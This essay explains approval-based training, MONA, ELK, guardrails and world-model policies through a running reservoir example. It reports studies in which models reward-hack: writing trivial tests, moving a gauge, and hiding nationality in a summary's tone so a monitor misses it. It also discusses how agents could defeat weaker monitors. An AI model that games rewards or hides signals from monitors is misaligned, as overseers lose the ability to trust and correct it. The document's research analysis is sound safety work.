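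Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage in this design. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will act carelessly, and someone will probably notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the problem. Arthur will also accept changes to its own design, or even a new overseer, if Hugh would approve of them.

One critic imagined a computer powerful enough to show a simulation of Hugh, the human overseer, every possible plan. It would eventually find a description that brainwashed him into approving. Defenders replied that the danger is smaller when Hugh rates single actions instead of long sequences, and that he should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the proposals. Christiano hoped to keep the overseer smarter by starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improving both together.

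*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* distinguishes Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Christiano's method for building such agents, from the intuition behind it. The intuition is that an agent that does only what its supervisors want won't lie to them, because they don't want it to lie. The essay warns that this sounds much simpler than it is.

A two-part system makes Hugh's job harder because its predictor is supposed to have more information about floods than any person. The hope that an overseer only slightly smarter than the agent would be enough depends on the agent having no information hidden from the overseer. An operator could easily be smarter than the policy that proposes releases and still have far less information than the predictor that ranks them.

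### Training on approval of each step

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used approval to train agents, to prevent multi-step reward hacks in which an early action looks harmless but lets the agent collect undeserved reward later.

Suppose the reservoir program earns a point for every storm in which the town's flood gauge stays dry, and it can move the gauge uphill. The overseer sees no use in this and scores the action −0.5. But moving the gauge raises the chance of a dry reading from 92% to 99% in each of the next 100 storms, which is worth seven points. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts those later points towards the earlier action, so the program learns to move the gauge for a net gain of 6.5.

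MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary training adds up all the rewards that follow an action, MONA scores action i by

r_i + A_i,

where r_i is the immediate reward and A_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer mustn't base this estimate on what the action turned out to do. Moving the gauge now scores −0.5 and leaving it alone scores zero, so the program leaves it alone. It can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

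Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same rewards at each step. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. Across ten training runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

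The loan experiment tested hidden communication. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In this artificial dataset, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the finances of a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as healthy if she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income if she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score didn't, and it was about as high as possible without using nationality.

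Camera Dropbox is a small grid game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole and score twice. In the main version, agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent didn't. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the researchers' released data to calculate rates for a neural-network version. Ordinary training produced the hack in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA produced the hack in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

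### What MONA gives up

MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have given the move a low score.

Requiring approval doesn't limit the agent to copying people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the expected result of an expert taking over right after it, an ideal MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. The same argument applies to the reservoir program that estimated what would happen if the operators took over tomorrow. Both improve on the expert by one step of planning at a time.

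The experiments don't show how much useful ability a system would lose under MONA. The researchers designed each setting so that a hack offered extra reward, and MONA was meant to make the system forgo that reward. A reservoir system might also miss an unfamiliar but excellent way of opening the gates, and no one has measured losses of that kind. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the day, because they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking. They offered it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

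MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A single high release that looks good in an incomplete summary is also a one-step failure, and training on approval would encourage it.

### When the approver consults the predictor

In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the resulting reward as approval for the rewritten application. The model returned to its earlier hack of putting nationality into the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to it. MONA works only if approval reflects whether a step seems good to the overseer, not how the step turns out.

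This is awkward for a two-part system, because its approver is supposed to consult forecasts of outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval. At one extreme, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves. At the other, the overseer watches the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Asking a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, falls between the two. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward without telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve the summary and unknowingly reward a hack.

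At the reservoir, an accurate forecast that moving the gauge will raise the chance of a dry reading to 99% could persuade an operator who had seen no use in the move. If the operator thought to ask, another forecast would show that the town is just as likely to flood as before. The market example is a thought experiment, and the paper doesn't test what happens when a strong predictor advises the overseer.

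Heath tested whether a learned model could take the overseer's place in Camera Dropbox. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. The best-calibrated version never produced the hack, but it produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of games. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most versions were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that predicted approval is safe.

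### Judging imagined futures

An approver could watch the predictor's forecast of what will happen instead of reading a summary. The ReQueST method does this with a world model trained on recordings of past behaviour. The computer generates short simulated sequences chosen to be informative, a person labels their steps as good, unsafe or neutral, and the labels are used to train a reward model. The computer then uses the improved reward model to generate more sequences, and the cycle repeats.

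In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues made two changes. A person produces the imagined sequences by playing inside the world model, which is much faster than computing them. The person then compares pairs of short clips and chooses a reason for each preference from fixed options, such as a car leaving the road.

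The reason changes how strongly the comparison affects the reward model. For clips with total predicted rewards R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If both clips are safe, the researchers set the training target for the preferred one at 75%, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. If only one clip is safe, the target is 100%, and training keeps pushing the rewards further apart. This gives safety more weight but doesn't guarantee that the resulting behaviour is safe.

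They tested the method in a car-racing game, using 600 recorded drives to train the world model. The table compares the effort that went into the best version of each method. The ReQueST figures come from the researchers' own rerun.

| Method | Answers from the person | Time spent answering | Time spent producing clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST, with labels | 3,675 | 102 minutes | 242 minutes of computing |
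| Played clips, with labels | 2,205 | 61 minutes | 5 minutes of play |
| Played clips, with preferences | 500 | 62 minutes | 5 minutes of play |
| Played clips, with preferences and reasons | 500 | 66 minutes | 5 minutes of play |

In ten test drives, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than the car trained with the same kind of preferences but no reasons (p = 0.02). It scored lower (p = 0.006) because it slowed down for turns. A conventional agent trained in the real game spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The world-model methods had no such accidents during training, although the recorded drives they learned from included some deliberate mistakes.

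A harder version added potholes and other cars. Giving one hazard less weight usually led the agent's car to hit it more often, and sometimes affected the other hazards too. For example, when the researchers reduced the weight on collisions, other cars knocked the agent's car into potholes.

No human approved the test drives themselves. The car simulated many sequences of actions and took the one that the reward model scored highest, so it was selecting for predicted approval. The method therefore depends on the reward model having learned the right preferences from the clips. Random answers to 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips did little harm, but driving performance collapsed once more than about 15% of the safety comparisons had wrong answers.

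Whether human approval stops the leak also depends on the clips. When two people judged the same 600 pairs, both skipped 172 of them, partly because the world model had produced visual artefacts. People can skip a clip that looks wrong, but they have no reason to skip one that convincingly leaves out a pothole.

Changing the colour of the grass or the road alone had little effect on the car's driving, but changing both made it much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to seek grey and avoid green. The people judging the clips wanted the car to stay on the road, but that rule fitted their answers equally well until the colours changed.

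### What the predictor knows and the picture doesn't show

A predictor can have the same problem with the meaning of a question. Suppose a camera watches the spillway gate, and somebody has replaced its feed with a recording of the gate on a calm day. A predictor trained to forecast the images may learn about the recording, because that helps it predict that the same bird will cross the picture every afternoon. It will then correctly forecast images of a sound gate, and an operator who approves plans by looking at those forecasts won't learn that the real gate has jammed.

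The operator could ask the predictor directly whether the gate works. Developers might train the system to answer such questions using examples whose answers people have already checked. The system could fit that data either by reporting the predictor's own estimate of whether the gate works or by reporting what a person watching the camera would believe. These two rules give the same answer whenever the person is right, so more examples of that kind can't distinguish between them.

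Human mistakes make this worse. If the recordings fooled the human labellers on 50 of 10,000 examples, an honest system's answers would differ from those 50 labels, while a system that imitated the labellers' beliefs would match all 10,000, so training would favour the imitator. Better checks would correct some of the 50 labels, but not those where the checks also missed the deception.

Researchers call getting such a system to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to avoid this problem by treating "the gate works" as a hidden variable from the start, although Bengio couldn't rule out that the variable's meaning would change over time.

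The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) limits what human approval can achieve. An operator can ask the right question, think carefully about the answer and still approve a disastrous plan because the answer misinformed them. Someone with the predictor's knowledge might reject the same plan.

### Searching for notes that a person can use

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version of Christiano's proposed answer. The method searches for background knowledge that would let a person answer hard questions, instead of training a model to answer them.

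The essay's example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. The people who will label new photographs don't know the breeds. A network trained on the labelled set might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", and would then miss a husky on grass. A person would think it far more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

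To use that judgement, the method searches for a set of notes, z, that maximises

ln P_H(z) + Σ ln P_H(y_i | x_i, z).

Here P_H(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes z before seeing the data. P_H(y_i | x_i, z) is the probability a person with the notes would assign to the correct label y_i for photograph x_i. The best notes are therefore believable and help a person predict the known labels. The person then uses them to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate that labeling so it can label the rest.

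People couldn't judge every set of notes the search considers, so models trained on human judgements do it instead. Those models learn from the same kinds of notes and photographs they will later judge. A person decides how to extend a network's rule from snow to grass, so the developers never rely on the network to do it.

In one set of notes at the reservoir, the camera might be live, and in another it might show a recording. Suppose a person at first finds the first set 10,000 times as plausible as the second. The water gauge downstream then gives several strange readings, each with a 10% probability if the camera is live and 50% if it shows a recording. Each reading favours the recording by a factor of five, so after six readings the factor is 15,625 and the notes about the recording score higher. An operator who has those notes will no longer trust the picture, and can say so when asked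 about the gate.

This would solve ELK if the search could put everything relevant that a predictor knows into the notes. The essay calls the method a research proposal and gives several reasons why that search is hard. The notes might be too long for anyone to read, so people would need AI assistants they could trust to find the relevant parts. Searching over possible long texts is also difficult because no gradient shows which changes would improve them.

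Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Text instructions for recognising a husky would be unusable for a blind person, because they would have to explain how to combine individual pixels into edges and shapes. Instructions about how proteins fold could be just as unusable for everyone. One alternative is to give people a neural network with notes on what its parts do, so that the blind person could use its detector for floppy ears.

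Those notes can be wrong too. If they describe a snow detector as a husky detector, the labels in the old photographs are still correct. A person might notice that the supposed husky detector responds to snow without any sign of ears or a tail, and reject the description as implausible. But it isn't clear that anyone could check a large network this way, or that the notes could cover everything the network knows.

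The method also inherits the person's sense of what is plausible. An operator who has seen ten dry years may give low marks to accurate notes about rare floods, and overcoming that judgement would take more data.

### When a guardrail should abstain

A guardrail doesn't depend on whether a person notices a problem, but strong optimisation against an imperfect check tends to find the check's errors.

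The loan experiment had a check of this kind. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any reference to nationality, even an indirect one. The penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1, but the ordinarily trained model's decisions still depended on nationality. The monitor missed the signal in the tone of the summaries.

That result is weaker evidence that training against a monitor teaches a model to hide things. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded references to nationality, but the model still used tone instead. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. They still compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor can't detect.

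One proposed reply, which Bengio also favours, is to have the guardrail abstain when it can't estimate the risk reliably. For example, it could compare its limit with the highest plausible risk instead of its best estimate. With a limit of 10%, it would approve a familiar release with a risk between 7% and 9%, but not an unusual schedule with a best estimate of 3% and a plausible range of 1% to 12%. A search would then gain less from finding an overly optimistic estimate, as long as the guardrail also gave that estimate a wide plausible range.

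Kazantzidis and colleagues tried a related check on the people who judged their clips. Several reward models predicted each answer, and the system asked the person to look again if the answer was far from the average prediction or the predictions varied too much. In a preliminary test, this easily caught obvious slips. Errors found by a search are likely to be harder to catch, because all the models may make the same wrong prediction with high confidence.

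Abstaining also tends to keep a system's actions humanlike, because the predictor's confidence is usually highest for common actions. But like the pessimistic imitator, such a guardrail would probably reject a new sequence of gate openings, even one safer than anything the operators had tried.

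## What changes when both parts share data, training or weights?

A guardrail trained alongside the policy it checks may have the same blind spots. In the reservoir example so far, the predictor and policy have been separate programs, linked only by forecasts. In many real systems the two parts are less separate, and training on outcomes can change the policy before it receives a forecast.

Suppose one network does both jobs. From the clouds and the water level it computes an internal number, or *feature*, that acts as an alarm level. One output turns the alarm into a flood risk, and another turns it into probabilities for the three releases. In an ordinary storm the alarm is 1 and the probability of a high release is 5%. The forecasts turn out to be too low, and training on new flood records corrects them by raising the alarm to 2. If each unit of alarm adds 1 to the log-odds of a high release,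 that probability rises from 5% to 12.5%, even though the policy read no forecast and no operator behaved differently.

More training on the operators' logs would bring the figure back to 5%, but only for storms like those in the logs. Blanking the forecasts wouldn't reveal the change either. Developers would have to train a second policy on the same human records, but not the flood records, and compare the two policies to find it.

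The table shows four degrees of separation. A *gradient* is the set of small changes to a network's weights that would reduce its loss. Developers can stop it at a chosen point so that the weights behind that point don't change.

| Arrangement | How outcome training reaches the policy | How to cut the path |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks and data | Forecasts the policy reads at run time | Withhold the forecasts |
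| Separate networks, with the policy trained inside the predictor | Situations and actions the predictor generates | Train on real records, or limit what the policy can pick up from generated ones |
| One shared body with two outputs | Gradients that change shared features, and forecasts if the action output reads them | Stop the gradients, freeze the shared body, or block the action output from reading forecasts |
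| One network asked two kinds of question | Any update, because the same weights answer both | No clean cut, though a frozen copy can keep answering the policy questions |

### Keeping the parts apart

Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, argue for separate networks. In their design, policy networks choose actions and send a copy of each choice to a world model, which predicts what will follow. They object to adjusting a predictive model with human feedback because the model then stops being faithful to its data. At the reservoir, a forecasting model retrained until operators liked its answers might report a 20% flood risk as 10%. Rao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which this separation made the world model easier to reuse for new tasks. For language models, though, the design is a proposal based largely on evidence about brains.

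Separating the data takes more care. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), an agent tries out actions and learns which action produces which change before it sees any demonstration. It then watches demonstrations that don't record the actions, infers the missing actions, and imitates them. The agent thus learns how the world works from its own experience and how to behave from the demonstrator. But the inferred actions become the policy's training data. If the agent mistakes the demonstrator's medium releases for high ones, its policy will make high releases and match the inferred actions perfectly.

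### Learning to drive inside the predictor

Comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that people install in ordinary cars. When a policy only imitates recorded drives, its small steering errors compound. Goff, Hogan and colleagues therefore let the policy drive in a simulator and trained it to recover from its own mistakes as a human would (*Learning to Drive from a World Model*, 2025).

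Their older simulator starts from a recorded image, estimates how far away everything is, and redraws the scene from the simulated car's position. Some flaws in the redrawn images depend on how far the simulated car is from where the human drove. A policy can use these flaws to work out where the human was and steer back there. It then does well in the simulator by relying on flaws that don't exist on a real road.

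According to *openpilot 0.11*, a release note from comma.ai, developers could prevent this only by improving the simulator's hand-written rules or by limiting how much information the policy's internal representation could carry, so that less of the telltale detail got through. They also typically kept the simulated car within four metres of its recorded position.

The newer simulator is a world model trained on video. Given recent frames and a movement of the car, it predicts the next frame. It also predicts the path a human would take, which supplies the policy's training target. If it predicted this path from past frames alone, the path would drift, just as a plain imitator's does. Goff and colleagues therefore also give the world model a piece of the recorded future, which they call anchoring. If the simulated car is half a metre too far left, the world model can then produce a path that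 rejoins the human's route. The policy has to produce the same actions without the future frames.

In the version behind openpilot 0.11, the world model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving, or nearly five years. Its input covers two seconds of the past and one second of the future, and it simulates up to seven seconds. During training, the developers add errors to the steering, braking and timing so that the policy learns to correct them.

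Anchoring risks misleading the policy about what its actions cause. The companion post to the paper, also called *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, shows simulated scenes changing to fit the recorded future, including a traffic light that turns green. If the human drove through the junction, the light has to change in time, whatever the simulated car does first. A policy that crept forward at red could therefore learn that green tends to follow. The supervising path also reflects knowledge the policy lacks, just as the expert's actions reflected knowing which box held the prize. Anchoring is useful for learning to get back into a lane, where the human's later position is a good guide, but much less useful for learning what creeping forward causes.

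Comma.ai deployed the method in two steps. In *openpilot 0.10*, the world model replaced a hand-tuned planner as the policy's supervisor, while the images still came from the older simulator. In openpilot 0.11, which the independent write-up *comma.ai openpilot* dates to 17 March 2026, the world model provides both the supervision and the images. Comma.ai believes this is the first real-world robotics agent shipped to users after training entirely in a learned simulation. It reports that the new policy chooses motorway speeds better, and that testers now use its speed control more than the older cruise control. Neither result measures how closely the policy's driving resembles a person's.

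The release note also states that a policy smaller than its simulator won't cheat, but gives no test of this. A small network needs only one useful fault to cheat, even though it can't store every fault in a large simulator, and detecting a smear that reveals the human's position may take very little capacity. The note argues more convincingly that a learned simulator improves with more data and computing power, so it should have fewer faults for the policy to exploit.

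A policy trained on a world model's imagined experience can retain the model's biases even if it never consults the model again, as the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker deliberately corrupting one generator, which contaminates every policy trained on its output.

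### Forecasting where a person would go

Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* splits imitation between two models. One predicts the situation a human player would reach next, and the other finds the action that leads there. Both use features from a shared encoder.

In the exact case, forecasting from the situation alone and then inferring the action only recovers the human policy, as we calculated in the reservoir example. This two-step method helps when demonstrations are scarce. In a video game, for example, the same view can require going straight on the first visit and turning right on the second, and a forecast of where the player is heading helps determine which move to make.

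Microsoft's researchers trained both kinds of agent on small datasets of human play. In a simple 2D game, direct imitation needed two to five times as many demonstrations to match the split method. In a commercial 3D game, it needed 66% more demonstrations. On one task in the 3D game, the split agent succeeded 85% of the time after 15 demonstrations, while direct imitation levelled off at around 60%. Forecasts that are too unreliable lead the split agent to the wrong action, and it can then do worse than direct imitation.

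The agent remains humanlike because its forecaster predicts the situations people bring about. The action-finding model looks for actions that lead to whatever situation it is given. Suppose the reservoir system's developers replaced the forecast of a typical operator's next water level with the level that best protects the town, say two metres lower by morning. If only a high release would reach that level, the system would choose a high release every time. The action-finding model would be unchanged and would still correctly identify the release needed. To prevent this, developers have to keep training the forecaster on what people did, without selecting the futures that turned out best.

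### Switching the paths on and off

World-action models are robot networks that predict both future video and the robot's actions. The action part usually imitates demonstrations, while the video part learns from what the cameras recorded, so these models are close to a two-part system whose parts share a network. Researchers can turn particular connections on or off and measure what each contributes.

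In *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026), Ma, Jiang and colleagues reversed a common design in which the network predicts the future and then infers an action from it. In their models, the video part uses the features that produce the actions, but the action part can't use the predicted video. They built one model on a vision-language network and another on a video generator, and trained four versions of each. A two-armed robot attempted five tasks, such as packing a drawer and stacking cups, 20 times each.

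| Training | Success, vision-language model | Success, video model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 83% | 66% |
| Video prediction added, with no access to action features | 87% | 72% |
| Access to action features, with the gradient stopped | 89% | 78% |
| Access to action features, with the gradient allowed | 96% | 83% |

The last two rows differ only in whether errors in predicting the video can change the features that produce the actions. Allowing this added seven points in one model and five in the other. With 100 attempts per version, the standard errors of those differences are about four and six points, so either could be chance. The full gains over imitation alone, 13 and 17 points, are much harder to explain by chance.

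Outcome training therefore seems to change the actions of a policy that never reads a forecast. Ma and colleagues also found that the video and imitation gradients mostly pointed in the same direction. This is mildly reassuring, but it applies to situations in the training data, where human actions are available to correct the policy. Success rates don't measure whether the robot's movements became more or less similar to those of the people who demonstrated the tasks.

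The video loss rewards features that help predict fixed camera recordings. It doesn't reward the robot for getting good results. If developers instead rewarded the whole network for accurately predicting the robot's own new experience, the robot could score well by leaving everything on the table where it was. The rule against rewarding a predictor for its effects is therefore even more important when training the predictor can also change the policy's weights.

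To examine the run-time path, Ma and colleagues used a model with the same architecture in which the predicted video feeds into the actions. Partway through a prediction, they added noise to the video and changed nothing else. The highest noise level raised the error in the robot's actions by 4.4% and 5.5% on two simulated benchmarks and by 0.2% to 1.2% on the real tasks. In their own design the increase is zero, because the predicted video does not feed into the actions.

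Blocking the predictor's forecasts from the policy at run time may remove only a small part of the predictor's influence. *Fast-WAM* (2026) kept video prediction during training but skipped it when the robot acted. Performance stayed competitive with versions that predicted the future before acting, but fell much more when video prediction was removed from training. A leak test that only hides the forecasts would miss most of what the predictor contributed to a system like this.

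How much the actions depend on the video components varies with the design. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) tested this by switching off selected video components in several models. Disabling the components that track where the robot should touch next did much less harm in Motus, whose action part can also read the image and the instruction through a separate branch. Disabling those that predict motion did more harm in models that carry out a whole series of actions before looking again. Developers can also weaken the connection between the two parts without cutting it. *NoiseGate* (2026) adjusts the amount of noise on each predicted frame, which controls how much that frame informs the actions.

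Stopping gradients in one direction still lets them flow in the other. In *BridgeWAM* (2026), only the imitation loss updates the action part, so errors in video prediction can't alter its weights, but both losses update the video part. A flood predictor trained this way would learn partly from the operators' releases, which reflect their belief that a 20% risk is 5%. Flood records would correct its forecasts for common storms, but for rare ones it could pick up the operators' optimism and lose some of the independence that makes it useful.

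Developers could protect the predictor by freezing it and training only the action part. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) reports that this limited performance to a notably low level, because the action part relied on the robot's readings of its own position and ignored the predictor's visual features. Performance improved when imitation training could also change those features, so in this case separating the two parts more strictly made the predictor's knowledge harder to use.

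### One network, two kinds of question

Developers could ask a single language model both "Will the town flood after a low release?" and "What would an operator do now?" The same weights would produce both answers, leaving no separate action part to protect, so it matters how much training on one kind of question changes the answers to another.

Training a model on one narrow task can greatly change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect went away when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. This suggests that the model generalized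 more from the sort of assistant that would write such code than from the insecure code itself.

This is only indirect evidence about predictors. An accurate flood forecast doesn't imply a malicious author, so there is no obvious reason for outcome training to spread malice. It could have a milder effect, though. After thousands of rewards for careful estimates of risk, a model might describe operators who calculate more carefully than real ones do, and a policy built from those answers would be less human than the behavior in the logs. Betley and colleagues didn't train on forecasts, so their experiment doesn't show how likely this is.

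Traits can also pass through data that one model generates for another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that broke the required format. A second model trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally failed when the two models came from different base models.

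If a reservoir policy and the predictor came from one base model, training the policy on scenarios from the predictor could pass on traits in the same way, and reading the scenarios wouldn't reveal those traits. Using different base models should prevent this kind of inheritance. Comma.ai's small policy and large simulator are different networks, so ordinary simulator faults are the more likely problem there.

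A direct test would start with a network that both makes forecasts and imitates human decisions. Researchers would measure its KL divergence from human decisions with no forecasts in the input, train it further on floods whose outcomes are known, and measure again. A control copy would get the same amount of training on unrelated facts. Some of the test decisions should involve situations missing from the human training data, because further imitation training can hide the change in situations the data covers.

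### Should the guardrail share the policy's network?

Bengio puts the policy and the guardrail in one network because he wants to control how both learn. A goal-seeking policy trained separately could learn from past rejections how to get around the guardrail, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he called the fully adversarial case hopeless. A developer who trains both can stop the policy from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain.

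This works because the developer controls the policy's training, which doesn't obviously require sharing weights. A developer could train two networks side by side and still withhold rewards for actions whose risk the guardrail can't estimate well. Sharing weights might help the guardrail by giving it the policy's knowledge, which would make it harder to fool. Either way, the guardrail's uncertainty has to be high where its risk estimates are wrong.

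The case for separation is that independent parts tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous release in 1% of storms. If a guardrail misses 2% of these releases, for reasons unrelated to why the policy proposed them, one gets through in every 5,000 storms. If both rely on the same faulty feature and the guardrail misses half, one gets through in every 200. Wang and colleagues list such shared failures as a risk of models that share representations and data. They also note that a model's assessment of a policy is weaker evidence if the two aren't independent enough.

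Separate networks don't guarantee the lower figure, because a policy that learns from rejections will learn to favour the releases the guardrail misses. But a policy trained only on human records never receives the guardrail's verdicts, so it can't learn where the guardrail is weak. Bengio's argument is therefore strongest for goal-seeking agents and much weaker for a human-imitating policy. Some danger remains if a scaffold searches through many of that policy's proposals, because the search can find the guardrail's mistakes without any learning.

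Bengio sees value in independent checks. Wiblin said that Anthropic seemed to be using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself, and suggested that a judge built very differently would be valuable even if it were less intelligent, and Bengio completely agreed. He had also warned that an agent could defeat a less capable monitor, and that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost. Developers who can afford the extra computing could train the policy and one guardrail together, then check the result with a separately trained guardrail, provided they never use the second guardrail's verdicts to train the policy.
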